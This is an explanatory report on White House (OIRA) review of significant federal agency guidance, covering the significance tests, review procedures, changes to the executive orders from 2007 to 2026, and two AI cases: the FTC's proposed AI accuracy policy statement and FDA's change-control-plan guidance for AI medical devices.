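# White House review of significant agency guidance, including guidance on AI

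## Agency guidance and how the White House reviews it

U.S. federal agencies tell people what the law requires mainly through rules and guidance. Rules, or regulations, have the force of law. Guidance, which does not, explains how an agency reads a statute or plans to use its discretion. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews important rules before agencies publish them. It also reviews some guidance, and the same tests apply to guidance on artificial intelligence as to guidance on other subjects. Officials and scholars have argued since at least 2007 over how far the review of guidance should reach.

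### Rules and guidance

To make most binding rules, an agency must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, considers written comments from the public, and then publishes the final rule. This procedure, called notice and comment, takes time and money, but it gives the people the rule will bind a say in it beforehand. They can also sue afterwards if they think the agency broke the procedure or exceeded its powers.

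The APA exempts "interpretative rules" (how the agency reads the law) and "general statements of policy" (how it means to use its discretion) from notice and comment. *Regulatory Guidance Processes* (2015), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, explains the exemption as a balance between public input and the need to conduct government business quickly. Officials can clarify an ambiguous term or announce a tentative plan without a long proceeding. This balance seems fair as long as guidance remains optional. A company should be able to ask to do things another way, and the agency should seriously consider the request.

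Everyone agrees that policy statements must not bind. But Nicholas Parrillo points out in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) that courts have split over whether interpretative rules may, and that most decisions let agencies apply them as rigidly as regulations.

Guidance comes as circulars, bulletins, manuals, letters and lists of frequently asked questions. Nobody has a complete collection. Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, cites estimates that an agency's guidance runs to twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations. Much of it is routine, but some is important enough to count as "significant", which means the White House may review it. GAO gives the example of a set of questions and answers that the Department of Education's civil rights office sent to schools and colleges in 2014 on their legal duties over sexual violence.

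### The four tests of significance

OIRA works under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, and the order confines its review to significant actions. OMB adopted the same tests for guidance in a 2007 bulletin. An action is significant if it may do any one of the following:

1. affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or do material harm to the economy or one of its sectors, to jobs, competition or productivity, to public health or safety, to the environment, or to state, local or tribal governments and communities;
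2. seriously conflict with, or otherwise interfere with, something that another agency has done or plans to do;
3. materially change what entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programs cost the budget, or change the rights and duties of those who receive them;
4. raise novel legal or policy issues that arise from legal mandates, from the President's priorities or from the principles of Executive Order 12866 itself.

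Only the first test contains a dollar figure. A document that imposes no costs can meet the fourth if it raises a new question that touches a statute, a presidential priority or one of the order's principles, such as the principle that the benefits of regulating should justify the costs. Because novelty cannot be calculated, the fourth test is the hardest to predict.

Guidance could have a $100 million economic effect even though it has no legal force. OMB gives the example, which GAO repeats, of an agency that announces fast-track permits for applicants who follow one narrow approach and leaves everyone else with a burdensome application and an uncertain outcome. Applicants will choose the fast track. However, none of the 25 offices in four departments that GAO examined reported issuing any guidance that met the economic test. Any guidance they classified as significant had qualified under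 one of the other three tests.

### How a review runs

OMB memorandum M-25-24, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, sets out the steps of a review. Jeffrey Clark (2025), OIRA's acting administrator, wrote it for independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which the President had just brought under OIRA's review. Clark counted guidance as regulatory action whether an agency publishes it in the Federal Register or elsewhere.

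The agency first sends OIRA a list of the actions it is planning and marks those it considers significant. The list goes to a desk officer, the OIRA analyst who deals with that agency. Within ten business days, the desk officer replies with a significance determination or, if the list lacks enough information, follows up with the agency. OIRA decides which actions are significant, and Clark warned agencies not to assume that it would agree with them. He also announced that OIRA would supplement the fourth test with concerns from the Supreme Court's "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to settle matters of great economic or political importance.

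An action that meets none of the tests can go straight to publication. For a significant action, the agency submits a complete draft that its leadership has cleared, with any cost-benefit analysis the order requires. The desk officer sends the draft to other agencies with a stake in the subject, to White House policy councils and to legal offices. Reviewers check it against the statute and the President's priorities and look for flaws in the analysis. OIRA passes their comments to the agency, and drafts may go back and forth several times. The order generally allows up to 90 calendar days for review; many reviews finish well before that, according to Clark, and some run over. The agency may not publish until OIRA finishes its review, and it may not change the substance after that.

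OIRA then records one of five outcomes:

- **Concluded without change:** the draft needed no substantive changes.
- **Concluded with change:** the agency changed the draft in response to the review.
- **Improperly submitted:** OIRA decided that the package was not appropriate for its review.
- **Returned for reconsideration:** OIRA sent the draft back to the agency.
- **Withdrawn:** the agency asked to have it back.

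An entry marked "concluded with change" does not reveal how large the change was or who asked for it.

### What the public can see

Anyone can look up pending and finished reviews on reginfo.gov, which OIRA updates daily. Each entry lists the document's title, the agency's short abstract, the stage the document has reached, the dates of the review, the document's significance and the outcome. Outside parties may ask to meet with OIRA while a draft is under review. Officials at these meetings listen but disclose nothing about the draft. OIRA posts the date and subject of each meeting, the names of the attendees and any papers they brought.

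The public cannot see the draft during review, or the comments that agencies and White House offices exchange. Once the agency publishes the document, members of the public can ask OIRA for the version the agency first submitted and for written correspondence between senior agency and White House officials. They can then compare the submitted and published versions to see what changed during review, though they often cannot tell who asked for the changes. Guidance that never reaches review is harder to trace. The log covers actions under review, and OIRA treats the significance determination as part of its confidential deliberations, so a document it judges not significant has no review entry.

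Reviewed guidance usually appears on the site at the stage "Notice", beside the stages for proposed and final rules. The Mercatus Center's *Where Is the OIRA Oversight of FDA Guidance Documents?* criticizes OIRA for describing this category only as documents announcing new programs or agency policies, which presumably includes guidance along with other things. The entries are also hard to sort in bulk. Marcum (2026), a former OIRA official, writes in *reginfo-tools* that the site has no public interface for software and that he had to build his own tools to extract its records.

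### Whether guidance binds in practice

Supporters of review point to the risk a company takes when it ignores guidance. President Trump wrote in *Executive Order 13891* (2019) that a guidance document may carry an "implicit threat" of enforcement even when it includes a disclaimer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues in *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* that agencies use guidance to effectively change the law while avoiding public comment, OMB review and Congress. *Evaluating Responses to Agency Evasion of OIRA* (2014) raises the possibility that agencies that find OIRA's review of rules burdensome will move policy decisions out of rules and into guidance.

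To learn whether guidance binds in practice, Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work. He spoke with most of them for 60 to 90 minutes and without a fixed questionnaire. Of those interviewed, 48% worked in industry, 26% were career officials at agencies and 19% came from non-governmental organizations and unions. Of the 100 who worked outside the agencies, 58 had once been agency officials. He found them by chain referral. Contacts at the Conference named people who knew guidance from experience, and those people named others. The interviews covered eight fields of regulation, and almost half of the people interviewed were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

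He concluded that regulated parties often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance and that agencies are sometimes unwilling to grant exceptions. The pressure varies with the regulatory scheme, and he traced it to four features. A company that needs an agency's approval will do whatever the agency seems to want, because a delay or refusal could seriously harm its business. When officials constantly monitor a company under rules too complex to obey perfectly, the company follows guidance to keep their goodwill. Many firms now employ compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator. Finally, where enforcement is likely and expensive to fight, and the penalties are severe, firms follow guidance to avoid being accused at all.

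Firms feel less pressure where these features are weak. Interviewees cited, for example, the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work and workplace safety regulation of most employers outside the largest firms.

Parrillo found little bad faith, unlike Robert Anthony, whose 1992 article on guidance described the problem largely as agencies deliberately coercing the public. Officials who refuse an exception usually have to consider that the applicant's competitors will protest or demand the same treatment, and they often lack the staff to examine each request properly. Parrillo did find some officials who refused simply because they thought their guidance was right. He considers this the most troubling case, since an agency so sure of its policy ought to make a rule.

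The study cannot give the share of guidance that binds in practice, because it used chain referral, which helps find knowledgeable people but is a poor measure of how common something is. It does back the supporters' premise for agencies that approve products before sale, especially the FDA. But if the pressure to follow guidance comes from the statute, the White House review they favor would not change it. Review can, however, provide a second check of the content before firms feel obliged to follow it.

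### Delay, politics and avoidance

Critics worry that White House review will delay guidance and discourage agencies from issuing it. David Vladeck, then a law professor at Georgetown, told a House subcommittee in 2007 that agencies often issue guidance in emergencies, and that review would make them "stop dead in their tracks" and let OIRA meddle in the substance. Sally Katzen, who had run OIRA under President Clinton, predicted that OMB's 2007 requirements, including review, would lead agencies to issue less guidance, which would hurt businesses that ask for it. Both statements appear in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Violation of Executive Order 13497* (2010), a letter in which five law professors also accused OIRA of using criteria hidden from outsiders to choose which documents to review.

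The two sides mostly agree on the facts about politics in these reviews, including that reviewers check drafts against the President's priorities. They disagree about whether reviewers should do this, which counting reviews cannot settle. Clark defends the practice as accountability, arguing that officials who wield executive power should answer to an elected President. A critic can reply that technical advice, such as advice on mercury in fish, should not depend on who won the last election.

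*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) reports that OIRA's reviews typically take about two and a half months. That average covers rules as well as notices, so it is only a rough measure of the delay for guidance. Ten weeks is a long wait for advice in an emergency, but Clark's memorandum provides for faster handling of urgent cases.

Few documents are involved. Crews, of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, counted 58 notices among OIRA's 449 reviews in 2025 and 64 among 554 in 2024. His *Ten Thousand Commandments 2024* gives 119 for 2023. The institute's *A Note on Rule Reviews* gives 103 for 2022, 72 for 2021 and 104 for the last year of President Trump's first term, compared with a few dozen in most years since 1993. The government's running total, *EO Review Counts*, lists 1,682 notices out of 47,465 reviews since 1980, or 3.5%. The Department of Health and Human Services, the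 FDA's parent department, accounted for 711 of them.

Since not every notice is guidance, the number of guidance documents is probably lower still. Crews put the number of guidance documents in effect in mid-2022 at more than 107,000, and officials at the workplace safety agency told GAO that they could easily produce 100 new or updated items in a year. At this scale, OIRA cannot have halted guidance across the government or supervised much of it. The counts leave out guidance that agencies gave up on before writing it. They also leave out any informal review that OIRA did not log, a possibility that the Mercatus Center raises.

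The numbers are low partly because agencies have had a large say in what counts as significant. OIRA staff told GAO in 2015 that they accepted the departments' own determinations, and these were not consistent. After the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban on recognizing same-sex marriages in 2013, several departments issued guidance on who now qualified for their programs. The Department of Education classed its first document as not significant and its later clarifications as significant. Agriculture and Health and Human Services classed none of theirs as significant.

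GAO also found a kind of avoidance that critics had not predicted. Officials at several offices said that, rather than spend resources on OMB review of significant guidance, they would typically propose a regulation, which at least lets them impose binding requirements. This suggests that agencies respond with more formality rather than silence, although the evidence is only what a handful of officials said about their own habits. Mendelson and Wiener (2014), in *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA*, doubt that the White House should try to prevent every such manoeuvre, because agencies will answer each countermeasure with another. They would have OIRA weigh the costs and benefits of responding, as it asks agencies to do for their rules, and tolerate some avoidance where the costs are greater.

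## How the rules on reviewing guidance changed, 2007 to 2026

Vladeck and Katzen were objecting to requirements that President George W. Bush and OMB had just introduced. Three later presidents each revoked a predecessor's order on guidance within days of taking office. OIRA has kept its power to review significant guidance because OMB traces that power to Executive Order 12866, which no president has revoked. The procedures around the review, such as public comment and public databases, have been added and removed.

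### The 2007 order and its revocation

*Executive Order 13422* (2007) amended Executive Order 12866 to cover guidance explicitly. Agencies had to give OIRA advance notice of any significant guidance document. If OIRA asked, they also had to send the draft and briefly explain why it was needed. OIRA would then tell the agency whether it had to consult further before issuing the document. The new section on guidance set no deadline for this consultation. It did not apply to most guidance on military and foreign affairs, to guidance on rules about an agency's own organization and staff, or to any category that OIRA's administrator exempted. In an April 2007 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget argued that the public, the issuing agency and other agencies should review guidance with a significant impact on society.

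President Obama revoked the order on January 30, 2009, removing the provisions on guidance documents from Executive Order 12866. About five weeks later, his budget director told agencies that the revocation had restored the review process used from 1993 to 2007 (Orszag 2009, *Guidance for Regulatory Review*). In those years, he wrote, OIRA had reviewed all significant agency actions, including policy and guidance documents, and these "remain subject to OIRA's review under Executive Order 12866". So the 2007 notification procedure ended, but review of significant guidance continued.

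Orszag's account of the earlier years is open to question. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the OMB Regulatory Review Process by Executive Order 13422* lists the review of significant guidance as an expansion of OIRA's role, which implies that such review was new in 2007. OIRA handled a few dozen notices in most years after 1993, which suggests that it saw some guidance before 2007, but the counts do not show that it saw every significant document.

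Orszag's legal reading is also debatable. Executive Order 12866 defines a regulatory action as a substantive agency action that issues a rule or is likely to lead to one, and a policy statement may do neither. The 2007 order defined guidance as a statement "other than a regulatory action". Still, under presidents of both parties, OMB has read Executive Order 12866 as Orszag did, including in the memorandum that Clark sent to the independent agencies in April 2025.

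OMB's 2007 bulletin on good guidance practices also remained in use after Executive Order 13422 was rescinded. The Department of Transportation's *Background on Guidance* lists the order as rescinded but still recommends the bulletin as useful.

### What the 2019 order added

President Trump went much further with Executive Order 13891 in October 2019. According to the text in the Federal Register, each agency had 120 days from the date of OMB's implementing memorandum to put all its current guidance into a single searchable database on its website and rescind whatever it no longer wanted. A document missing from the database could not stay in effect unless OMB granted a waiver.

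Within 300 days, each agency also had to write procedures for guidance into its own regulations. Every guidance document would have to state that it does not bind the public, and people would be able to petition the agency to withdraw or change it. Significant guidance would need three further steps before publication:

- at least 30 days of public comment, with a public response to the major concerns;
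- approval by the head of the agency, or by the head of one of its components if the President had appointed that person, with no power to delegate the decision;
- review by OIRA under Executive Order 12866.

An agency could skip the comment period if it had good cause and explained why in the document. It could also agree with OIRA to drop any of the steps for urgency, safety, health or other compelling reasons. According to Orszag, the third step was not new. The main change for the public was the chance to comment on a draft, which the Administrative Procedure Act does not require for guidance.

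The order's definition of guidance left out agencies' decisions in individual cases, rules about their own organization and procedure, legal advice within the executive branch, and internal instructions not meant to have a substantial effect on regulated parties. Advisory opinions, no-action letters and similar answers to people who ask how the law applies to them did not need the extra steps for significant guidance. The Treasury kept a separate agreement with OIRA on which Treasury actions OIRA would review. The order also exempted most matters of foreign affairs, defense and national security, criminal investigations, and civil enforcement by the Department of Justice. It did not cover independent regulatory agencies, because it used the definition of an agency in Executive Order 12866.

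The order gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. Its procedures would have more force as agency regulations, which a new president cannot cancel simply by revoking an order. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The FROGs are back* counts 32 departments, agencies and commissions that had issued such rules by the time President Trump left office in 2021. One was the Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2019), which moved three internal directives into the Code of Federal Regulations.

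### The revocation of 2021

On his first day in office, President Biden issued Executive Order 13992, which revoked the 2019 order and several other Trump orders on regulation. He left Executive Order 12866 in force. Agencies no longer had to maintain the databases or follow the extra steps, unless their own regulations still required it.

By the institute's count, 24 of the 32 agencies then repealed those regulations. The Department of Transportation repealed its rule in April 2021, arguing that its internal procedures already contained many of the provisions and that the rest could slow important work. The Commerce Department, which includes the Patent Office, did not repeal its rule until December 2024, and the Department of Justice followed in January 2025.

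OIRA seems to have kept reviewing guidance after the 2019 order ended. The yearly number of notices under review fell at first, but by 2023 it was higher than in the last year of the first Trump administration. If the reviews had stopped, the number would probably have collapsed.

Critics of the revocation point to the volume of guidance instead. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against rulemaking through guidance, reports in *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026) that the number of guidance documents grew by 46% between fall 2020 and summer 2022, from more than 73,000 to almost 110,000. Some of the growth may be older documents that agencies had not listed in 2020, when the databases were new, so the increase is weak evidence that the revocation caused agencies to write more.

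### Whether the 2019 order returned in 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked dozens of his predecessor's orders, including Executive Order 13992, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). An energy order of the same day, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), revoked it again. Executive Order 13992 had ended the 2019 order, so revoking it might seem to have brought the 2019 order back.

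Executive Order 14148 has no clause reviving earlier orders. For acts of Congress, under section 108 of title 1 of the U.S. Code, repealing a repeal does not revive the original act unless the new act expressly provides for it. That section does not cover executive orders, so it is only an analogy here.

A supporter of revival could cite OMB's own practice in 2009 and 2025. Orszag treated the 2009 revocation as restoring the earlier text of Executive Order 12866. President Biden raised the economic test of significance to $200 million in 2023, and when Executive Order 14148 revoked that change in 2025, OIRA went back to $100 million. But both of the revoked orders had amended Executive Order 12866, which was in force all along, so revoking them removed only the amendments. The 2019 order was a separate order, and after January 2021 none of it was left in force to restore.

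Two OIRA memoranda from 2025 also suggest that the 2019 order did not come back into effect. In March, Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, took his definition of significant guidance from the 2019 order "when that order was in effect". He probably would not have added those words if it were in effect again. In April, he wrote in the present tense that "guidance document" has the same meaning as in the 2019 order, but this is compatible with the March memorandum because an official can borrow a definition from an order that has lapsed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which strongly supports the 2019 order, was still predicting in early 2025 that the President would reinstate the databases and procedures.

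The 2019 order therefore probably did not come back into effect, although no court or later OMB memorandum appears to have settled the matter. If it did, agencies would again have to maintain guidance databases, and those that repealed their procedural rules would have to write new ones. Significant guidance would again need 30 days of comment and a senior official's approval. If it did not, these steps are optional unless another law or the agency's own rules require them. Either way, OIRA reviews significant guidance under Executive Order 12866.

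### The Transportation Department restores its procedures

An agency can restore the procedures without waiting for an answer. The Department of Transportation proposed to do so in May 2025, in a notice also called *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2025), and received 18 comments, most of them supportive. OIRA received the final rule on February 24, 2026 and cleared it four weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves DOT Rulemaking Procedure Final Rule* (2026).

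The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) took effect on May 27, 2026. Lawyers must clear every guidance document, which should avoid words such as "must" unless it is describing an existing legal requirement or addressing the department's own staff. Significant guidance needs the Secretary's approval, OIRA review and normally at least 30 days of comment. The Secretary must also approve guidance that is not significant but is important to the department, for example because it is likely to attract press or congressional attention. Anyone may petition the department to withdraw or change a document, and it should answer within 90 days.

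In 2021 the department worried about delay. It now expects any delay to be minimal, based on its past experience with the procedures, and believes that better guidance will make up for it. One commenter wanted the department to go further and have the Secretary's office review all guidance, but the department rejected this as a poor use of its resources. Another wanted a formal economic analysis for every document. The department chose a good faith estimate of costs instead, reasoning that guidance imposes no direct costs but companies may spend money following it.

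The rule leaves unclear whether the 2019 order is back in effect. One provision refers to guidance that is significant "under Executive Order 13891", as if that order were in force. That wording may be left over from the earlier version, and the provision requiring OIRA review cites Executive Order 12866. The department justified the rule by its benefits and by current policy, not by a duty under the 2019 order.

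### The ten-for-one order and the cost of guidance

Since Executive Order 14192, the ten-for-one order of January 2025, a guidance document's significance also helps determine whether the agency must offset its costs. Under Clark's March memorandum, a guidance document counts as a new regulation if it is significant, OIRA has reviewed it, the agency has issued it in final form and its total costs are above zero. For each such document, the agency must take ten actions that reduce regulatory costs, and the savings must cover the document's costs. For fiscal year 2025, each agency's total added cost had to be significantly below zero. Starting with fiscal year 2026, OMB limits the total cost each agency may add in a year.

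If an agency issues guidance that will cost companies $150 million to follow, it needs ten cost-cutting actions that together save at least that much. If they save $200 million, the agency can keep the extra $50 million as credit for a later rule or guidance document. Credits do not expire, and an agency may ask OMB for permission to use another agency's. Agencies calculate costs and savings over the full life of each measure, in 2024 dollars and at a 7% annual discount rate.

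Clark interprets guidance broadly. The term may cover "Dear Colleague" letters, which the government uses to explain its student aid programs, and changes to existing guidance. It may also cover an instruction to an agency's field staff if the instruction materially affects how they deal with people outside government. Speeches, legal briefs and purely internal policies do not count.

OIRA may exempt guidance with trivial costs. Clark's example is a rule that would cost $50,000 spread over many people and is significant only because it raises a novel issue. In an emergency, an agency can usually issue its guidance first and find the savings later. Guidance on immigration, defense or foreign affairs is exempt altogether.

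These rules give agencies a new reason to argue that their guidance is not significant. An agency that succeeds avoids review and does not have to find ten offsetting actions. Clark tried to limit this by telling agencies to get OIRA's determination before they publish. The accounting also favors repeal, because a cost-cutting action does not have to be significant to count. An agency could help offset an important new rule by withdrawing minor guidance, as long as the withdrawal saves money. OIRA may withhold credit from agencies that split up a single repeal to earn more credit.

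### Clearing out old guidance

Other measures in 2025 dealt with guidance already in effect. Executive Order 14219, of February 2025, told agencies to list existing rules to rescind or change, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that the order explicitly includes guidance. According to Clark's summary, the rules to be listed include those that are unlawful, those whose costs to private parties outweigh the public benefits, and those that unjustifiably impede technological innovation. In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lending to consumers, withdrew 67 guidance documents at once.

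The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, applies the policy to AI. It asks OMB to work with all agencies to find and then revise or repeal rules and guidance that unnecessarily hinder the development or use of AI. This gives OMB a role in guidance that may never have counted as significant or been seen by OIRA. The plan does not create a separate review for new AI guidance, which still goes through the ordinary process.

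OIRA has also sped up reviews of repeals. JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation* describes an October 2025 memorandum that limits review of most deregulatory actions to 28 days, or 14 days for repealing regulations that are unlawful on their face. It counts guidance among "regulatory actions." The ordinary limit is 90 days, which OIRA can extend once by up to 30 days, but some reviews take longer. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CEQ Guidance on NEPA and Emergencies* (2025) reports that guidance on environmental review in emergencies, from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, went to OIRA on May 8, 2025 and came out on December 8. Vladeck's earlier concern about delay therefore still has some force.

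### Independent agencies and the FTC's statement on AI

Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, ended the exemption from review for independent regulatory agencies, which include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Federal Reserve remains exempt when it sets monetary policy, but not when it supervises banks. Clark's April memorandum gave the agencies four days to comply fully, and he also applied the ten-for-one order to them.

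Many of these agencies are run by commissioners who vote on what to publish, and some used to release drafts or make statements after a vote. Clark told the agencies not to disclose a draft before OIRA has finished reviewing it, unless a statute requires them to. Commissioners may announce that they have voted to send a draft to OIRA, but they should not reveal its contents. If they make a substantive change after the review, they must send the document back to OIRA.

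The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires such commissions to hold their meetings in public. Clark relies on a 2019 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which concluded that talks between OIRA and an agency's staff or chair are not meetings under the act. The commissioners may still have to meet and vote on any changes that result from the review.

Independent agencies now submit guidance to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists the reviews open on September 8, 2026, including Consumer Product Safety Commission guidance on modernizing its injury data collection system and a policy statement from the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads.

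The clearest test for AI is the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until July 31, 2026. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, had directed the commission to explain how federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission would use its power over unfair or deceptive practices against AI companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed aims, such as an ideological agenda, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's AI law appeared to coerce companies into altering outputs, and that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict. Colorado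 has since revised its law.

The statement looks like significant guidance. It raises a new legal question about one of the President's priorities, which is enough to meet the fourth test, and Clark's April memorandum extends that test to significant federalism issues. It is unclear whether OIRA reviewed the statement. The September list has no entry from the FTC, but it covers only reviews that were open that day. OIRA could have finished reviewing the proposal before the commission published it, and the commission may not yet have submitted a final version.

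## FDA guidance on planned changes to AI medical devices

Companies need FDA's permission to sell many medical devices. An FDA guidance document explains how a company applying to sell a device can also get permission for future changes to the device's AI software. FDA has published three versions since 2023. The guidance plausibly meets the fourth test of significance, but the public record shows no sign that OIRA reviewed any version.

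### Why updates are a problem

FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. AI software fits this approach poorly because its makers often retrain it on new data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market through the "510(k)" route for moderate-risk devices, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market can use a third route, called De Novo.

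After a 510(k) clearance, a company must file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly alters the intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, which need a supplement for most changes that affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every few months could therefore have to file repeatedly, or hold back improvements to avoid filing.

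### What the law allows and what a plan contains

FDA suggested in a 2019 discussion paper that a company describe its future changes to a device in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which FDA would review along with the device. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has cleared or approved. FDA may require the plan to include labeling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

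The section applies to every type of device, as an official explained in an FDA webinar in January 2025. It also limits how far devices can differ from what FDA examined. A competitor that claims equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version FDA originally authorized, not a version later changed under the plan.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for AI software have three parts:

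- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the company intends to make and how the device should perform afterwards.
- **Modification protocol:** how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the update must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will reduce the risks.

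Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and catches 90% of cases. It expects to retrain the model on images from more hospitals. In its first submission, it describes this change and sets a target of at least 93%, with no increase in false alarms. The protocol requires a test on new X-rays from hospitals that did not supply the training data. In the impact assessment, the company considers the risk that the new model will do better on average but worse for some patients, such as children, and commits to checking each group separately.

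A year later, the retrained model catches 94% of cases and passes the other checks, so the company releases it to hospitals without a new submission. If it had caught only 91%, the company could not have released it under the plan. Having the software look for tumors as well would change its intended use and normally require a new submission. The guidance also covers software that updates itself automatically.

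### Three versions of the guidance

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2023) announced the first draft of the guidance on April 3, 2023, and the agency took comments for three months. FDA issued the final version on December 4, 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* calls it largely consistent with the draft. FDA widened the scope from machine learning to all AI, and RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, notes a new section on version control. The agency also clarified what the labeling should say about a plan and how companies should monitor their devices after an update.

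FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, calls the December version "initial guidance", but FDA had already called it final. FDA's web page for the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists no changes. Its summary describes the same three parts and three routes to market, so the basic scheme appears unchanged.

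Some of the December text had gone out of date. It took its definitions of AI and machine learning from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also endorsed the principles of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Updating these passages would have been an obvious reason to reissue the document, but FDA's page does not give a reason.

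The August 2025 version appears to be current, and the Congressional Research Service still described it as the final guidance in June 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a separate PCCP document for medical devices that the agency hoped to finalize that year. The August 2024 draft of that document applies the same idea to devices without AI, so it would probably supplement the AI guidance.

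### Does the guidance meet any of the four tests?

The guidance probably falls well short of the $100 million economic test. If 300 new AI devices a year came with plans, each plan would have to cost or save more than $330,000 on average to reach that figure. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers of AI devices were not using plans. In addition, the exemption from new submissions comes from the statute, so only the extra effect of FDA's advice on how to use it can be attributed to the guidance.

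The economic test also covers material harm to public health or safety. FDA still reviews every plan under the ordinary legal standards for the device, and the guidance does not lower them. This counts against the possible objection that FDA might approve a weak plan and so let a harmful update reach patients.

The second test, a serious conflict with another agency, is unlikely to be met because only FDA authorizes medical devices. The third test is slightly more likely to be met, since it includes user fees and companies pay FDA fees for their submissions. Plans that replace submissions could reduce that income, but so few companies use the plans that the change is unlikely to be material.

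The remaining ground for finding the draft significant is novelty. When FDA published the draft in 2023, section 515C was three months old, and the draft explained how companies could use it for software that keeps changing. Approving changes in advance departed from judging each one as it came up. AI was also a priority for both President Biden and President Trump. OIRA could reasonably have called the draft significant on these grounds. It could also have decided that the draft was not significant because Congress had already settled the main legal question and FDA was only filling in technical details. The case for significance is weaker for the 2025 reissue, because by then the policy was no longer new.

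### Cost or saving under the ten-for-one order

In *Impact of 10-for-1 deregulatory executive order will extend beyond 'regulations'*, DiAngelo (2025) warned that the ten-for-one order, as written, would effectively stop FDA from issuing guidance. Under the similar 2017 order, which required agencies to remove two regulations for each new one, FDA had published guidance largely without interruption and could argue that a particular rule was not significant or cost almost nothing. The 2025 order explicitly included guidance, which seemed to leave less room for such arguments. Clark's memorandum the following month again allowed some of these arguments by counting only significant guidance with costs above zero, and FDA has kept issuing guidance since.

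The 2023 and 2024 versions came too early for the order to apply. Whether it applies to the August 2025 version depends on the net cost. Suppose a company spends $150,000 preparing a plan, and each submission it avoids would have cost $50,000. It loses $50,000 if it makes two updates, breaks even at three and saves $100,000 at five.

Because plans are voluntary, a company will usually prepare one only if it expects to save money or time. This suggests that the guidance saves money overall, in which case FDA would not have to find ten offsetting actions and might even claim a credit. But use of plans has been low, and some companies may have decided that a plan is not worth the effort, so the overall saving is uncertain. It is also unclear how much of any saving is due to the August reissue, since companies could already follow the December version. If FDA changed little in August, the reissue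 adds almost no cost or saving.

### What the record shows

The Federal Register notices for the 2023 draft and the 2024 final version do not mention a review under Executive Order 12866. They mention OMB only in connection with the Paperwork Reduction Act, a separate law under which OMB approves forms and other government requests for information. FDA explained that the guidance relied on requests OMB had already approved. The 2024 notice lacks a regulation identifier number, which OIRA uses to track documents under review. This is only weak evidence that OIRA did not review the guidance, since an agency could leave the number out of its notice. FDA's page for the 2025 version does not mention OIRA.

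The lack of an entry in the public log does not show that OIRA refused to review the guidance. FDA and OIRA may have agreed that it was not significant, in which case the log would have no entry.

The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* lists what agencies completed under the ten-for-one order in fiscal year 2025, which ended six weeks after the reissue. It includes 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones. FDA's entries include guidance on generic drug applications, treatments for serious bacterial infections, and animal studies for dental bone grafts. These were probably counted as savings, since so few of the listed actions were regulatory. The PCCP guidance is not on the list, so FDA does not seem to have claimed a saving for it or had to offset a cost.

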